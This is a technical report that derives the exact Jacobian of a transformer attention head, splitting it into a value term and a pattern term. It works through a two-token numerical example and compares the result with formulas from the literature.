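# The Jacobian of an attention head: the value term and the attention-pattern term

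## What does it mean to differentiate an attention head?

An attention head moves information between tokens in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which the model splits its text. At each token, the head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds up transformed copies of those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights. Both the weights and the copies depend on the vectors, so a small change to one token's vector changes both the content the head copies to a later token and the weights it uses there. The head's derivative, called its Jacobian, is exactly the sum of two terms, one for each effect.

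### The residual stream and one head

A transformer keeps one vector of $d$ numbers for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a linear map to the vector, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its dimension $d$ is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. A single attention head works in a much smaller space, whose dimension $d_h$ is often 64 or 128.

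The usual description of an attention head comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small transformers by researchers at Anthropic. They introduced the terms "QK" and "OV" but do not claim that the individual points are new. A survey, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), credits the key rearrangement to Elhage, Kobayashi and their respective colleagues.

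Write $x_i$ for the vector that the head receives at position $i$, as a column. The head has three matrices of shape $d_h \times d$, namely $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and one of shape $d \times d_h$, which is $W_O$. It first forms a query $W_Q x_i$ for the token that is doing the attending and a key $W_K x_j$ for each token it could attend to. The score of the pair is the dot product of query and key, scaled down by the square root of the head dimension:

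$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores of query $i$ into weights, by exponentiating them and dividing by their total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

These weights are positive and sum to one, and they form the attention pattern $A$. The sum stops at $i$ because a language model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so $A_{ij} = 0$ whenever $j > i$. The weights share a denominator, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others.

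Separately from all this, the head computes a value $W_V x_j$ for every token. It averages the values with the weights in row $i$ of the pattern, and $W_O$ maps the average back up to $d$ dimensions. The result,

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j,$$

is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$.

A layer contains many heads that run in parallel. Most implementations stack the heads' averages into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, running each head alone, and adding the outputs. The heads therefore don't interact at this step, and because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, we can differentiate each head separately.

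### Two matrices instead of four

The four matrices enter the computation only in pairs. The score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ through their product,

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

and the output depends on the other two through

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

Both products are $d \times d$ matrices of rank at most $d_h$. Nobody would run a model this way, since multiplying out the products wastes a great deal of computation, but for analysis they are the better objects. Rotating every query and every key by the same rotation changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and leaves all scores as they were. So the individual entries of a query have no meaning of their own, whereas $W_{QK}$ is the same before and after. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, which makes their $W_{OV}$ the transpose of this one,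 while their $W_{QK}$ is the same matrix as here.)

The second formula for $h_i$ also shows that a head is linear in the source vectors $x_j$ if the numbers $A_{ij}$ are constants. The output $h_i$ is then a weighted sum of the source vectors, each multiplied by the same matrix. Doubling all the source vectors doubles the output, and changing one of them has an effect that doesn't depend on the others. Elhage and colleagues use this as a thought experiment, in which they record the patterns on one run of the model and impose them as constants on a second. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes a training procedure that produces such heads. After some ordinary training, it replaces the patterns of selected heads with fixed ones, discards their queries and keys, and resumes training. The output of those heads then depends on the input only through the values.

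In an ordinary head, the pattern is a nonlinear function of the inputs, so multiplying the inputs by the pattern is not a linear operation, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) point out in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head moves information from is separable from what it moves, which is right for a given pattern. But a small change to the vector $x_j$ generally affects both, because $x_j$ enters the score through $W_{QK}$ and the copied content through $W_{OV}$.

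This notation can also accommodate the biases and rotary position encoding found in real models. Biases on the values and the output don't affect the Jacobian, because the attention weights sum to one and so these biases add the same constant to $h_i$ whatever the pattern. A bias on the queries does matter, since its product with the keys varies from token to token, but we can absorb it into $W_{QK}$ by giving every $x_i$ an extra entry that is always one. Rotary position encoding, a common way to encode the distance between two tokens, inserts a rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$ that depends on $i - j$. For a given pair of positions, the score has the same form as before, with the rotation included in $W_{QK}$.

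Normalisation is the larger complication. Modern transformers rescale each residual-stream vector just before a head reads it. The two common schemes are LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, and RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. Both then apply learned constants, which we can fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. Subtracting the mean is linear, so we can fold that in too, but we can't fold in the division because the divisor depends on the vector.

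The simplest way around this is to let $x_i$ stand for the vector after normalisation, as this report does from here on. The head is then exactly the function in the formulas above, but a derivative with respect to $x_k$ is not a derivative with respect to the raw residual stream. To get the latter, one multiplies by the Jacobian of the normalisation step, which can remove part of a perturbation. For example, a small change that only lengthens the raw vector disappears almost entirely when normalisation rescales it.

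### The Jacobian and its blocks

For a function of one variable, the derivative is the slope of the straight line that best matches the function near a point. The Jacobian does the same job for a function that takes a vector and returns a vector. It is the matrix $J$ for which

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta,$$

with an error that shrinks faster than $\delta$ itself as $\delta$ goes to zero. Each entry of $J$ is the rate at which one output number changes with one input number. The matrix belongs to a particular point: the same head on a different sentence has a different Jacobian, even though its weights are the same.

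A head over $n$ tokens takes in $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers and puts out $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers, so its full Jacobian has $nd$ rows and $nd$ columns. It is much easier to read when one cuts it up by position, as Kim and colleagues do, into an $n \times n$ grid of blocks of size $d \times d$. The block in row $i$ and column $k$ is

$$J_{ik} = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_k},$$

the matrix that converts a small change at position $k$ into the resulting change in what the head writes at position $i$. If several tokens change at once, their first-order effects add up: $\Delta h_i \approx \sum_k J_{ik}\,\delta_k$.

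No token attends to later ones, so the blocks with $k > i$ are zero. The diagonal blocks, where $k = i$, differ from those below the diagonal because the perturbed token also forms the query.

The full Jacobian is very large. Most of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues have heads of dimension 64, a residual stream of dimension 768 and a context of 2,048 tokens. For one of these small heads on one document, the Jacobian has about 2.1 million blocks on or below the diagonal, each with about 590,000 entries, for a total of more than a trillion derivatives. Anyone describing even a single block has to summarise it.

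Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, for example, reduce every block to a single number, its norm. Their blocks run from the model's input embeddings to its predictions, so each one combines many heads and layers. To motivate comparing attention with these norms, they consider a single layer and hold its attention weights fixed, which leaves out the second of the two routes. Whether that omission matters for a given head depends on the sizes of two matrices.

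### Directions, gains and two kinds of size

The standard tool for describing what a matrix does to a vector is the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix $M$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$M = \sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^\top,$$

where the $v_m$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the $u_m$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the $\sigma_m$ are non-negative numbers in descending order. Multiplying $M$ by a vector $x$ then amounts to measuring how much of $x$ lies along $v_m$, scaling that amount by $\sigma_m$, and writing the result along $u_m$, for every $m$. The right singular vectors $v_m$ are the directions that the matrix reads, the left singular vectors $u_m$ are the directions that it writes, and the singular values $\sigma_m$ are the gains.

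With $d = 768$ and $d_h = 64$, $W_{OV}$ has at most 64 non-zero gains, so at least 704 perpendicular directions of a source vector have no influence on the content the head copies from it, though they may still influence the source's attention score.

$W_{QK}$ takes two vectors and returns a number, without writing anything to the residual stream, so its left and right singular vectors are both directions that the head reads. The score is $\sum_m \sigma_m (u_m^\top x_i)(v_m^\top x_j)/\sqrt{d_h}$, where the head reads the right singular vectors $v_m$ in the attended token $x_j$ and the left singular vectors $u_m$ in the attending token $x_i$.

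There are two natural ways to boil the gains down to one number. The Frobenius norm is the root of the sum of their squares,

$$\|M\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_m \sigma_m^2},$$

and it measures the response to a random perturbation. If the entries of $\delta$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$, the expected squared length of $M\delta$ is exactly $\varepsilon^2 \|M\|_F^2$. An appendix to *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026), which concerns networks that predict how an environment will evolve, uses this identity to read the norm of a Jacobian as the amount by which a network amplifies noise in its observations.

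The spectral norm is the largest gain, $\sigma_1$. Kim and colleagues define it as the greatest length of output that any input of length one can produce, and the input that produces it is $v_1$.

The Frobenius and spectral norms can differ widely. Suppose one matrix has a single nonzero gain of 8 and another has 64 gains of 1. Both have a Frobenius norm of 8, so random noise gets through equally strongly on average, but their spectral norms are 8 and 1. The Frobenius norm of a matrix of rank $r$ lies between $\sigma_1$ and $\sqrt{r}\,\sigma_1$. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) notes that penalizing the Frobenius norm during training shrinks a weight matrix in all directions, while penalizing the spectral norm acts only on the top one.

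Neither number depends on which perturbations occur in a model. The Frobenius norm gives every direction equal weight, including directions in which the vectors from real text hardly vary.

### One nudge, two effects

Suppose that in the sentence "The lamp on the desk flickered", a head at "flickered" gives "lamp" a weight of 0.25 and spreads the other 0.75 over the remaining tokens. Suppose also that, in one entry of the head's output, $W_{OV}$ turns the vector of "lamp" into 3 and that of every other token into 1. The head's output in that entry is then $0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 1.5$.

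Now suppose we nudge the vector of "lamp" so that its 3 becomes 3.1 and its score rises by 0.1. If the weights stayed fixed, the altered content would raise the output by $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$. But the higher score also raises the weight on "lamp" from 0.25 to about 0.269 and lowers the weight on tokens that contribute 1 instead of 3. With the old content, this redirected attention alone would raise the output by about 0.038, so it is the larger effect in this made-up case. The actual increase is 0.065. The remaining 0.002 comes from the extra weight on the extra content and belongs to neither effect alone. If the nudge were ten times smaller, both effects would shrink about tenfold, while the remainder would shrink about a hundredfold. The remainder vanishes in the limit, so the derivative can be an exact sum of two terms even though a finite change is not.

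The two effects can point in different directions. If the same nudge had lowered the score of "lamp" by 0.1, the output would have fallen by about 0.013, even though the content copied from "lamp" had gone up. So the sizes of the two terms don't generally add up to the size of their sum, and quoting them as percentages of it can be misleading.

A real head has $d$ output entries instead of one, and "lamp" can be nudged in $d$ independent directions, some of which change mostly the content and others mostly the score. Each effect is then a $d \times d$ matrix, and the two matrices sum to the block $J_{ik}$, with "flickered" at position $i$ and "lamp" at position $k$. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) calls the two routes the "value path" and the "weight path". The value path gives the value term, which is the block computed with the attention pattern held constant. The weight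 path gives the pattern term, which is the contribution from changes in the pattern.

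## How does the derivative separate into a value term and a pattern term?

The head's output $h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ is a sum of products, and a small change in the vector $x_k$ can change both factors of a product. By the product rule, the derivative is the sum of a value term, which comes from the change in $W_{OV}\, x_j$, and a pattern term, which comes from the change in $A_{ij}$.

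The value term takes one line to derive. The pattern term takes longer because $x_k$ affects the attention weights only through the scores, so we need the derivative of the weights with respect to the scores and the derivative of the scores with respect to $x_k$.

### The product rule

For $k \le i$, differentiating the output gives

$$J_{ik} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_{OV}\, \frac{\partial x_j}{\partial x_k} \;+\; \sum_{j \le i} W_{OV}\, x_j\, \frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial x_k}.$$

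In the first sum, $\partial x_j / \partial x_k$ is the identity matrix when $j = k$ and zero otherwise, because the tokens' vectors are separate inputs to the head. The sum therefore reduces to its $j = k$ term, $A_{ik} W_{OV}$, which is the value term.

The second sum is the pattern term. In it, $\partial A_{ij} / \partial x_k$ is a row of $d$ partial derivatives, one for each entry of $x_k$. The column $W_{OV}\, x_j$ times this row is a $d \times d$ matrix, so the second sum has the same shape as the first.

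### From scores to weights

The softmax is easiest to differentiate after taking a logarithm:

$$\log A_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}.$$

Now raise the score $s_{il}$ of some token $l$. The first piece changes only if $j = l$. The derivative of the second piece is $e^{s_{il}}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is $A_{il}$. Writing $\delta_{jl}$ for the number that is 1 when $j = l$ and 0 otherwise, the logarithm changes at the rate $\delta_{jl} - A_{il}$. Multiplying by $A_{ij}$ turns this into the rate for the weight itself:

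$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{il}} = A_{ij}\,(\delta_{jl} - A_{il}).$$

When a token's score rises, its weight increases at the rate $A_{il}(1 - A_{il})$, and every other token's weight decreases at the rate $A_{ij} A_{il}$. For "lamp" in the earlier example, the formula gives an increase of $0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.1 \approx 0.019$, which accounts for the rise to about 0.269.

Kim and colleagues give the same derivative in matrix form, as $\mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^\top$, where $a$ is the row of attention weights written as a column. Each column of this matrix sums to zero because the weights always total one, so their changes must cancel. Each row sums to zero because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights.

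To see what the head's output does, multiply each change in weight by the content that the head copies from that token, and add up:

$$\sum_{j \le i} W_{OV}\, x_j\, A_{ij}(\delta_{jl} - A_{il}) = A_{il}\, W_{OV}\,(x_l - \bar{x}_i), \qquad \bar{x}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j.$$

The vector $\bar{x}_i$ is the attention-weighted mean of the source tokens, and $W_{OV}\,\bar{x}_i$ is the current output $h_i$. So when the score of token $l$ rises, the output moves from its current value towards what the head copies from $l$, at a rate proportional to the current weight on $l$. For "lamp", whose content was 3 while the output was 1.5, the output moves by $0.25 \times (3 - 1.5) \times 0.1 \approx 0.038$, as before.

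### From the token to the scores

The score $s_{il} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_l / \sqrt{d_h}$ has the attending token's vector on the left and the attended token's vector on the right. The nudged token $k$ can appear in either place.

As a source, token $k$ appears only in its own score, $s_{ik}$. The derivative of that score is the row $r_i^\top$, where

$$r_i = \frac{W_{QK}^\top\, x_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

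is the key-reading direction of query $i$. It is the one direction in which a nudge to a source changes the score that this query gives it.

As the attending token, $k$ appears in every score of the row, but only if $k = i$. The derivative of $s_{il}$ is then $x_l^\top W_{QK}^\top / \sqrt{d_h}$, which differs from source to source. Putting the two roles together,

$$\frac{\partial s_{il}}{\partial x_k} = \delta_{lk}\, r_i^\top + \delta_{ik}\, \frac{x_l^\top W_{QK}^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

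Both pieces are present when a token attends to itself, because $s_{ii}$ contains $x_i$ twice.

The pattern term is the sum over $l$ of $A_{il} W_{OV}(x_l - \bar{x}_i)$ times this row. The first piece picks out $l = k$ and leaves $A_{ik} W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)\, r_i^\top$. The second piece leaves

$$\delta_{ik}\, W_{OV} \Big[ \sum_{l \le i} A_{il}\,(x_l - \bar{x}_i)\, x_l^\top \Big] \frac{W_{QK}^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

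The bracket is a covariance matrix. We can replace $x_l^\top$ with $(x_l - \bar{x}_i)^\top$ without changing the sum, because the deviations $x_l - \bar{x}_i$ average to zero under the attention weights. That gives

$$C_i = \sum_{l \le i} A_{il}\,(x_l - \bar{x}_i)(x_l - \bar{x}_i)^\top,$$

the attention-weighted covariance of the source vectors. The whole block is therefore

$$J_{ik} = \underbrace{A_{ik} W_{OV}}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{A_{ik} W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)\, r_i^\top}_{\text{key part}} + \underbrace{\delta_{ik}\, \frac{W_{OV}\, C_i\, W_{QK}^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}}_{\text{query part}},$$

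where the key part and the query part together make up the pattern term. Nothing in the derivation is approximate, so the equality is exact for any weights and any input.

### What each part does to a nudge

Multiplying the block by a small change $\delta$ in token $k$ gives a value term of $A_{ik} W_{OV}\,\delta$. The head copies the change as it would copy anything else from that token, in proportion to the attention weight $A_{ik}$.

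The key part takes the dot product $r_i^\top \delta$, which is the change in the score of token $k$, and moves the output by that change times $A_{ik} W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)$. Whichever way we nudge the token, the key part moves the output along the same line, and a nudge perpendicular to $r_i$ has no effect through the key part. The key part is therefore a rank-one matrix, regardless of the head's size.

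The key parts for a given query also sum to zero over all sources, since $\sum_k A_{ik}(x_k - \bar{x}_i) = 0$. Changing every source's key by the same amount would shift all the scores equally and leave the pattern unchanged. The value terms, by contrast, sum to $W_{OV}$.

The query part describes the effect of a nudge to the token's query. The nudge alters the scores of all the sources, and attention moves towards those whose scores rise more than average. The output then moves towards whatever those sources have in common, which is why a covariance appears. If all the attended tokens had the same vector, $C_i$ would be zero and nudging the query would not change the output.

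The query part does not have the weight $A_{ii}$ as a factor. If a token's attention to itself is almost zero, the value term and the key part of its diagonal block are small, but the query part can still be large because the token's query still determines how its attention is spread over the other tokens.

### The output side is shared

All three parts begin with $W_{OV}$, so the pattern term depends on $W_{OV}$ as well as $W_{QK}$. $W_{QK}$ determines how a nudge changes the attention weights, but that change reaches the residual stream only through the content the weights multiply. A head with $W_{OV} = 0$ would have no pattern term, however much its attention moved. A head can also shift its attention from one token to another without changing its output if $W_{OV}$ maps both tokens to the same vector.

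A nudge to the input can change the head's output only in directions that $W_{OV}$ can produce, even when the attention pattern varies. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) uses this in a proof about how training signals travel between positions. The Jacobian of one head's output with respect to an earlier token has rank at most the head dimension, even when it includes the derivative of the attention weights.

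The value term responds to a small change in the input only through $W_V$, so if $W_V$ maps that change to zero, any effect on the output comes from the pattern term.

### Agreement with published formulas

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, credit Kim and colleagues with the first closed form of this Jacobian. Kim and colleagues leave out the value matrix, which amounts to setting $W_{OV}$ to the identity, and note that the middle matrix in the query part is a covariance. Yudin and colleagues restate the formula with the value matrix included. They keep the formula's transposes but define the score matrix as the transpose of the original one, so anyone who copies their block formula needs to swap the score matrix and its transpose.

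The closest match comes from Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, who need the Jacobian in order to bound how sharply attention can respond to its input. Their Lemma C.2 nudges all tokens at once, by $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, and gives the change in the head's output at position $i$ as

$$V \sum_{j} P_{ij}(x_j - \bar{x}_i)\, x_i^\top M^\top \epsilon_j \;+\; V \sum_{j} P_{ij}\, \epsilon_j \;+\; V \sum_{j} P_{ij}(x_j - \bar{x}_i)\, x_j^\top M\, \epsilon_i.$$

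Here $P$ is the attention pattern, $V$ is the value matrix $W_V$, and $M$ is the paper's matrix $A$. The paper defines $A$ as $K^\top Q / \sqrt{k}$, which is $W_{QK}^\top / \sqrt{d_h}$ in this report's notation.

Setting every nudge except $\epsilon_k$ to zero recovers one block. The middle sum becomes $P_{ik} V \epsilon_k$, the value term. In the left sum, $x_i^\top M^\top = r_i^\top$, which gives the key part. The right sum vanishes unless $k = i$. In that case it gives the query part, because $\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j - \bar{x}_i)\, x_j^\top = C_i$. The lemma covers a single head without an output matrix. Multiplying on the left by $W_O$ turns each $V$ into $W_{OV}$ and makes the two formulas identical.

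In Lemma C.2, every token can attend to every other. Castin and colleagues also give a version for language models, where the only change is that the sums stop at position $i$. They also work out the case with biases, where the key bias drops out because it adds the same amount to all the scores of a query. The query bias $b_Q$ appears explicitly only in the key part, where $W_Q x_i + b_Q$ replaces $W_Q x_i$ in the key-reading direction. It affects the value term and the query part only by changing the attention weights.

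In *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, Hankemeier and Schilling derive the same three parts from the product rule and name each one. They use queries $q_i$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ instead of the combined matrices, and they also leave out $W_O$. In their formulas, $\otimes$ denotes an outer product, a column times a row.

| Part | Formula with combined matrices | Name in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* | Expression there |
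|---|---|---|---|
| Value term | $A_{ik} W_{OV}$ | value path | $\alpha_{ik} W^V$ |
| Key part | $A_{ik} W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)\, r_i^\top$ | key path | $\frac{\alpha_{ik}}{\sqrt{d_k}}(v_k - h_i) \otimes (W^K)^\top q_i$ |
| Query part | $\delta_{ik} W_{OV}\, C_i W_{QK}^\top / \sqrt{d_h}$ | query path | $\frac{\delta_{ik}}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m \alpha_{im} v_m \otimes (W^Q)^\top (k_m - \bar{k}_i)$ |

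The entries match once we substitute $v_k = W_V x_k$ and $q_i = W_Q x_i$. In the key part, $(W^K)^\top q_i$ equals $W_{QK}^\top x_i$. The paper's $h_i$ is the average of the values before the output matrix, so $v_k - h_i$ equals $W_V(x_k - \bar{x}_i)$. In the query part, $\bar{k}_i$ is the attention-weighted mean of the keys, and the sum equals $W_V C_i W_{QK}^\top$.

The paper's discussion of the query path doesn't always match its formula. In a summary bound for the diagonal block, the paper multiplies all three parts by the expected weight $\alpha_{ii}$, but the query path in the table doesn't have that factor.

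The same issue affects how they interpret one of their experiments. They trained a model to forecast road traffic and, in one variant, used a mask to stop each time step from attending to itself. The variant did about as well as the model without the mask (a mean absolute error of 3.997 against 3.989 at the longest of the main forecasting horizons). They write that the mask suppresses the query path, but by the formula, setting $A_{ii}$ to zero removes the value term and the key part from the diagonal block and leaves only the query part. The query part remains because the masked time step still forms the query that scores all the others.

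*Echo* (2026), a paper on an alternative to attention for long contexts, contains a formula that can be used to check the query part separately. With the keys and values held fixed, the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query vector is $V^\top (\mathrm{diag}(\alpha) - \alpha\alpha^\top) K / \sqrt{d_k}$, where the rows of $V$ and $K$ are the values and keys. Since the query is $W_Q x_i$, multiplying by $W_Q$ on the right and $W_O$ on the left reproduces $W_{OV}\, C_i W_{QK}^\top / \sqrt{d_h}$. *Echo* also notes that the rank of this derivative is at most $T - 1$ for $T$ attended tokens. With two tokens, for example, the rank is at most 1, because the query can only shift weight from one token to the other.

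Other papers make the same split under different names. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), which studies why transformers favour certain positions, separates a "Value Pathway" from a "Score Pathway" and applies the output matrix to both. It differentiates the residual stream after the layer, so its diagonal blocks also contain an identity matrix for the vector that passes through the layer unchanged. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) describes the value term as "direct value transport" and treats the query and key contributions separately. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) writes all the blocks at once with a Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of one matrix by that entry times a second matrix. In the present notation, the value term of the full Jacobian is then $A \otimes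 W_{OV}$.

### A head with two tokens

Two tokens with two-dimensional vectors are enough to see all the parts at work. Let

$$x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = I, \qquad W_{QK} = \ln 3 \cdot I,$$

with the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ already absorbed into $W_{QK}$. The head copies vectors unchanged and gives high scores to tokens that resemble the query. We look at its output at token 2.

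The two scores are $s_{21} = \ln 3 \cdot x_2^\top x_1 = 0$ and $s_{22} = \ln 3 \cdot x_2^\top x_2 = \ln 3$. Their exponentials are 1 and 3, so the attention weights are $1/4$ on token 1 and $3/4$ on token 2. The attention-weighted mean is

$$\bar{x}_2 = \tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac34 x_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 \\ 3/4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is also the output $h_2$, and the key-reading direction is $r_2 = \ln 3 \cdot x_2 = (0,\ 1.099)^\top$.

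Now nudge token 1. The value term is $\tfrac14 I$, and the key part is

$$\tfrac14 (x_1 - \bar{x}_2)\, r_2^\top = \tfrac14 \begin{pmatrix} 3/4 \\ -3/4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.099 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.206 \\ 0 & -0.206 \end{pmatrix}.$$

There is no query part, because token 1 isn't the one attending. The block is the sum,

$$J_{21} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.206 \\ 0 & -0.206 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.206 \\ 0 & 0.044 \end{pmatrix}.$$

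Each column shows the effect of a nudge along one axis. If we move token 1 a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the first axis, its score stays the same because $r_2$ has no component in that direction, and the output moves by $\varepsilon/4$ along the same axis.

A push along the second axis makes token 1 resemble the query more. The copied content still adds $0.25\varepsilon$ on the second axis. But the weight on token 1 also rises by $0.206\varepsilon$ at the expense of token 2, which adds $0.206\varepsilon$ on the first axis and subtracts $0.206\varepsilon$ on the second. The net change is $0.044\varepsilon$ on the second axis and $0.206\varepsilon$ on the first, even though the push had no component along the first. Holding the pattern fixed would instead give $0.25\varepsilon$ on the second axis and zero on the first.

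A perturbation of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on the second axis changes the head's output by $(0.00207,\ 0.00046)$, close to the block's prediction of $(0.00206,\ 0.00044)$.

The diagonal block $J_{22}$ has all three parts. The value term is $\tfrac34 I$. The key part is

$$\tfrac34 (x_2 - \bar{x}_2)\, r_2^\top = \tfrac34 \begin{pmatrix} -1/4 \\ 1/4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.099 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.206 \\ 0 & 0.206 \end{pmatrix},$$

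the exact negative of the key part for token 1, as it must be when the key parts of one query sum to zero. For the query part we need the covariance:

$$C_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3/4 \end{pmatrix} - \bar{x}_2 \bar{x}_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3/16 & -3/16 \\ -3/16 & 3/16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_2 W_{QK}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.206 & -0.206 \\ -0.206 & 0.206 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the three gives

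$$J_{22} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.956 & -0.412 \\ -0.206 & 1.162 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.412 in the second column is twice 0.206 because lengthening $x_2$ raises its score for itself both as a key and as a query.

### Which part is larger?

The two norms introduced earlier give these sizes:

| Block | Part | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J_{21}$ | value term | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| $J_{21}$ | key part | 0.291 | 0.291 |
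| $J_{22}$ | value term | 1.061 | 0.750 |
| $J_{22}$ | key part | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| $J_{22}$ | query part | 0.412 | 0.412 |

In the diagonal block, the value term is larger in both the Frobenius and spectral norms. It is also larger than the key and query parts combined, whose sum has a norm of 0.651. For token 1, the value term has the larger Frobenius norm, but the key part has the larger spectral norm.

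The value term in $J_{21}$ has a gain of 0.25 for nudges in any direction. The key part has a gain of 0.291 along the second axis and zero along the first. For random nudges, the value term therefore has the larger root-mean-square effect, although its largest possible effect is smaller.

The gap between the two answers grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose we append 62 zeros to each token vector and keep $W_{OV} = I$ and $W_{QK} = \ln 3 \cdot I$ in 64 dimensions. The attention weights don't change, and the key part only gains zeros. The value term now has 64 gains of 0.25 instead of two, so its Frobenius norm rises to 2, nearly seven times that of the key part. The spectral norms are still 0.25 for the value term and 0.291 for the key part. Any claim about whether the value term is larger or smaller than the pattern term therefore needs to specify the norm.

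## What makes each term large or small?

For a given head, the size of the value term depends only on the attention weight, since its Frobenius norm is $A_{ik}\|W_{OV}\|_F$. The pattern term also depends on the tokens' vectors. It grows when the source tokens' vectors differ more after multiplication by $W_{OV}$, and when a small change in a token's vector has a larger effect on the attention scores. For every token except the attending one, we can compare the two terms with a single exact formula.

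### The ratio for a source token

When $k \neq i$, the block has no query part, so the pattern term is just the key part, $A_{ik} W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)\, r_i^\top$. This is a column times a row, and the Frobenius norm of such a matrix is the length of the column times the length of the row. Both terms contain $A_{ik}$, which cancels when we divide one norm by the other:

$$\frac{\|\text{key part}\|_F}{\|\text{value term}\|_F} = \frac{\|W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)\|\;\|r_i\|}{\|W_{OV}\|_F}.$$

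A small attention weight shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it doesn't by itself tell us which one is larger.

The first length in the numerator is the distance between what the head copies from token $k$ and the head's current output $h_i$. The second is the maximum rate at which a small change to a source can change its score. Multiplying $W_{OV}$ by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so writing strongly to the residual stream doesn't by itself make either term larger relative to the other.

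For the spectral norm, we replace $\|W_{OV}\|_F$ in the denominator with the largest singular value of $W_{OV}$. The numerator stays the same because the key part has rank one. The ratio can then be up to $\sqrt{d_h}$ times larger, which is a factor of 8 for a head of dimension 64.

The same two lengths appear in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, which averages the norms over all $T$ source tokens of a query. The weights sum to one, so the average value term is $\|W_V\|/T$. The average key part is at most $1/T$ times the largest product of the two lengths. A longer sequence therefore shrinks both terms on average, and its length alone doesn't determine which is larger.

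The weight does affect the ratio indirectly, because $\bar{x}_i$ contains $x_k$ itself. Let $\bar{x}_{i \setminus k}$ be the weighted mean of the other sources, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Then $x_k - \bar{x}_i = (1 - A_{ik})(x_k - \bar{x}_{i \setminus k})$, and the absolute size of the key part is

$$\|\text{key part}\|_F = A_{ik}(1 - A_{ik})\; \|W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_{i \setminus k})\|\; \|r_i\|.$$

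If we raise the weight from 0 to 1 and hold the vectors fixed, the value term grows steadily from 0 to $\|W_{OV}\|_F$. The key part grows until the weight reaches one half, then shrinks back to 0.

### When the key part vanishes

The factor $1 - A_{ik}$ shrinks the key part toward zero as token $k$'s attention weight approaches one. At that limit, the weight can't rise any further, and the head's output equals what it copies from that token. A head never reaches the limit, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly one.

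The key part also vanishes if all the sources have the same vector, or if $W_{OV}$ maps them all to the same output, no matter how the head spreads its attention over them.

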